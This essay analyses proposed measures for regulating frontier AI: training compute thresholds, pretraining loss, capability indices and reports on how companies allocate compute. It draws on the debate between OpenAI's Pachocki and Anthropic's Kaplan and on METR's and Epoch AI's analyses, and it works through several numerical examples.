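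In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler respond to Hooker by name and concede much of her case. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because compute correlates only imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each of these three correlations were 0.9 and the errors were independent, compute and risk would have a correlation of 0.73. If each were 0.7, it would be 0.34. The correlation between capability and risk may be the weakest, since risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

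They disagree about what a threshold is for. Heim and Koessler want to use it only as a first filter, and then to test the model and assess its risks to decide which safety measures it needs. They argue that a crude measure is acceptable if the duties attached to it cost little to meet and a regulator can lift them later. They compare it to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, even though a platform doesn't suddenly become dangerous at that number.

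This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because those models can pass the later tests. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which may never reach those tests unless another rule brings them in, such as the European Commission's power to designate smaller models. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. This suggests that the American thresholds already miss models that a regulator would want to examine.

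Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only pretraining. They knew that later improvements could help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, but fine-tuning then usually took only about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and regulators couldn't practically ask for a new figure after every small change. That practical objection still holds, but the claim that later stages take little compute is out of date. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took a fifth as much compute as the original pretraining.

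They don't think it's obvious whether regulators should raise or lower the thresholds over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower them, since at the eight-month rate a result that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 needs only 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, well under the EU's threshold. But computing is also getting cheaper, so more small companies will cross any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26. A regulator that lowered the threshold to keep up with better algorithms would have even more models to examine, many of them from companies far behind the leaders.

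## Would another measure compare models better?

Training compute misses much of the gain from better data and methods. Parameter counts, GPU-days, cost and energy miss it too, and effective compute can correct for it only roughly. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated another measure, the base model's loss, which measures the result of pretraining. The other main candidates are reports on how a company divides all its computing power and indices that combine many test scores.

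### OpenAI's case for pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use pretraining loss to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. In his view, most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and later techniques put that intelligence to use. He describes this learning as compression, because a model that predicts text well can store it in less space. A token takes one bit to store if the model gave it a probability of one half, but about ten bits if the model gave it a probability of one in a thousand.

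Pachocki published results for 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. Each base model predicted the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of training. 机器之心 lists several of the losses: 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.876 for GPT-4.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model from November 2026 that OpenAI hasn't released. GPT-4o's loss is equivalent to a perplexity of 2.47, and GPT-6.2 Astra's to 2.14.

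Loss has several advantages over a benchmark. It sums up a broad range of ability in one number, it doesn't reach a maximum score as quickly, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki also hopes that it can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Unlike training compute, loss reflects better data and algorithms as well as more computation. Anthropic agrees on this last point. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that loss reflects a model's ability far better than total training compute does.

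Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, though, because the code and the base models are private. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki himself named: losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to tests that a developer can act on, they miss progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. OpenAI also admits that its test set is small (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

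### Why did OpenAI's loss fall so fast in 2026?

Two days after Pachocki's article, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of his data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The analysis fits two straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for this ratio is 4 to 10, according to 机器之心.

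Steady growth in compute wouldn't produce such a bend, because under a scaling law the yearly falls should get smaller. Something else must have changed, either at OpenAI or in what the test measures.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, offers a fairly ordinary explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model called Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months separate Spud from what gw takes to be the completion of GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining. Outsiders usually put the length of the largest runs at three or four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one bigger run using chips it hadn't been able to use well before. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

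METR's own slopes are compatible with this. From February 2024 to November 2026, the two lines fall by about 0.16, an average of about 0.06 a year. That is less than three times the earlier rate, which is low because it includes the two slow years. A larger training run could plausibly explain much of the remaining increase, since GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is nearly four times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. So the sevenfold figure describes the chart correctly but probably overstates how much faster OpenAI's research was going in 2026.

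The test may also favour recent models. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that newer models train with more emphasis on code, so they could improve on a test made of code without improving as much elsewhere. He worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but is concerned that the published losses may not correct for OpenAI's change of token vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer vocabulary has longer tokens, uncorrected figures would understate progress before 2026 and make the later fall in loss look more abrupt.

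Cotra and Denain discuss what additional data would help to interpret the change. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. That chart would show whether the newer models lie further along the old scaling curve or on a lower one.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he disagrees with Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

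The table shows part of the evidence, as reported by 机器之心. The last column is the score on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Model | Loss on the company's own data | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
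| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Most of that difference came from reinforcement learning, which loss measured at the end of pretraining doesn't reflect. GPT-4.5 has both a lower loss and a lower score than o3, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

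This is a strong argument, particularly as half of it uses OpenAI's own losses. But its clearest examples come from 2024 and 2025, when companies were adding reinforcement learning to base models that had barely changed. In more recent data, which 机器之心 gives for seven Claude models from June to November 2026, the correlation between loss and score is about −0.95. Some of that correlation is unavoidable because both numbers improved over time, and there are exceptions, such as an unreleased August model that has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points less. Still, ranking Anthropic's late-2026 models by loss would have put them in nearly the same order as ranking them by score.

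How much does loss miss on average? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for models whose weights anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the losses of the base models behind them. He then fitted

capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The constant c, the yearly gain among models with equally good base models, came to 6.9 points. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued at a fixed loss (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models. It might well not, since a company that couldn't lower its loss any further would put more effort into everything else.

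### How a company could shift its loss

A company subject to a limit on loss would want its model's loss to look worse than it is. Kaplan lists several ways to do this without harming the finished product. The developer could change how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining. It could add other training objectives alongside next-token prediction, or switch to text diffusion, a different way of generating text. It could also leave the test text in a format unlike the training text. The developer would give up little by doing any of this, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss.

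Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it gives every token with a Z in it a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's loss on almost any long text would be infinite. An auditor would notice that immediately. Cases are harder when a company has a good reason for a change, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, and nobody can say for certain whether the change counts as cheating. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out what it can do.

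These tricks matter less if people use loss only to compare models. A company might then want its loss to look better rather than worse, for example to impress investors, and could train on text that resembles its own test set. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be worthwhile as one part of a larger agreement.

### Why the two companies' losses can't be compared

Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 with Fable 5.2's 0.237 doesn't show which base model is better, because each company used its own data and units. Faisal reports that Kaplan advises comparing only the shapes of the loss curves.

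The choice of unit can by itself create a large gap. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, so that the negative logarithms of the probabilities they give to its tokens add up to 200 in both cases. One model's vocabulary divides the file into 250 tokens and the other's into 320. Their losses per token are

200 / 250 = 0.80 and 200 / 320 = 0.625.

The difference of 0.175 is larger than OpenAI's improvement from GPT-4.5 to its unreleased model. Dividing by the number of bytes in the file instead of tokens removes this problem, because the byte count is the same for every model.

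Different test texts are a more serious obstacle, and no conversion can correct for them. A company with tidier, more repetitive code would report lower losses. A company's models may also have learned its programmers' shared habits from other code in training. If the models helped write the test code, they would have a further advantage over a rival's models.

The solution is to test every model on the same new text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build such a test set fairly easily, and Ivanov's study supports them. He collected web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences in vocabulary. Losses on the three mixtures were closely related, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. This also weakens Ord's objection to testing on code, at least for open-weight models.

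To test a closed model, the tester would need access to the base model, which companies rarely offer to the public. The tester would also have to keep the test text away from developers, since a model that had trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss. Using the same text for every model would make the losses comparable, but a model trained on more text of that kind would still do better.

### Capability indices

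An index such as Epoch AI's measures the finished model, including what it gained from reinforcement learning. It is also the easiest of these measures to check, because anyone who can use a model can run the same tests. Kaplan wants developers to track such an index together with loss. He argues that a company can't easily make its score look worse, because it would have to release a worse product or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

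Inflated scores are the greater worry when comparing models. A developer can train a model on problems that resemble the tests, and its score then rises faster than the ability the tests are meant to measure. Loss on unseen text is less prone to this inflation because few developers train towards a particular test of it.

Testing conditions also affect the result. In Anthropic's data, Fable 5.2 scores three points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic tested the Claude models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the settings available to the public. A three-point lead is too small to mean much under those conditions. The scale also has no natural unit, so a model that gains ten points near the bottom hasn't necessarily improved as much as one that gains ten points near the top.

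The choice of tests can even change whether progress appears to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several measures and found that progress sped up on other measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on an index built from a test called WeirdML V2. In that test, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, an index made mostly of popular tests may exaggerate how much models have improved at other tasks.

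METR encountered a related problem in its analysis. OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in 2026, but according to 机器之心, the growth in its models' scores on Epoch AI's index didn't accelerate as much. A given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in points, so neither measure can simply replace the other.

### How a company divides its compute

Training compute covers only the training of one model, and companies use much of their computing power for other work. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the speed of its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

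*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 17 September 2026) describes Anthropic's proposal for measuring the pace of AI development. Companies would report how they allocate compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well they oversee their AI agents. Outside evaluators working within each company would monitor the figures, with access to internal data comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. Without such access, readers have to trust the company's figures.

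Outsiders can estimate parts of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the total computing capacity that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI each use for research, training and running models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the estimates cover the capacity a company uses, whoever owns it, because some developers rent most of their chips.

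An allocation report says little about any one model. Suppose a company has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s and devotes 10 percent of them to final pretraining runs for a year. At 40 percent utilization, that gives

50,000 chips × 365 days × 86,400 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.4 = 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The company could have used this 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train one very large model or twenty models of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP each. If it published only the 10 percent and kept the number of chips secret, readers couldn't calculate even the total.

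Companies would also have to agree on the categories. When a model writes answers during reinforcement learning, the chips do the same work as when it serves customers, and a company might count that compute under training, research or running models. Two companies with identical operations could therefore publish quite different allocations.

### Why a fall in loss still needs a compute figure

The measures answer different questions:

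| Measure | Question it answers | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How much arithmetic went into this model? | Outsiders, roughly, if they know the design or the chips |
| Pretraining loss | How well does the base model predict a given text? | Anyone with both the base model and the text |
| Capability index | How well does the finished model do on a set of tests? | Anyone who can use the model |
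| Compute allocation | What does the company use its chips for? | Auditors with access to its records |

Loss can show that one base model predicts text better than another, but not why. An invented example shows what is missing. A company's loss falls from 0.90 to 0.80 in a year. Suppose that, with unchanged methods and data, loss follows

loss = F + k / C^0.18,

where F is the floor that no amount of compute can get below. To produce the whole fall by itself, compute would have to grow by a factor of

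((0.90 − F) / (0.80 − F))^(1/0.18).

| Floor F | Growth in compute that would explain the fall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9× |
| 0.50 | 4.9× |
| 0.70 | 47× |

If the floor is 0.50 and the company used 4.9 times as much compute, its methods and data contributed nothing to the improvement. If it used three times as much, they made each FLOP about 1.6 times as effective. If it used no more compute than before, they account for all of the improvement. The published losses are the same in every case, so they can't show which happened. The unknown floor on Pachocki's list of problems matters so much because, as the table shows, uncertainty about F alone can change the answer from a factor of two to a factor of nearly fifty.

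Separating the effect of better training recipes from that of better data requires another experiment, again with known compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained small models on the combinations. Because the models had trained on different data, they couldn't be ranked by loss on a fixed text, so Patel and Han used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and better recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much.

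Patel and Han warn that this may not hold for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. They also think the main value of better recipes was to make very large runs possible, which small runs can't show. Their biggest runs used about a hundred-millionth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute. Only the leading companies could repeat the comparison at anywhere near Astra's scale.
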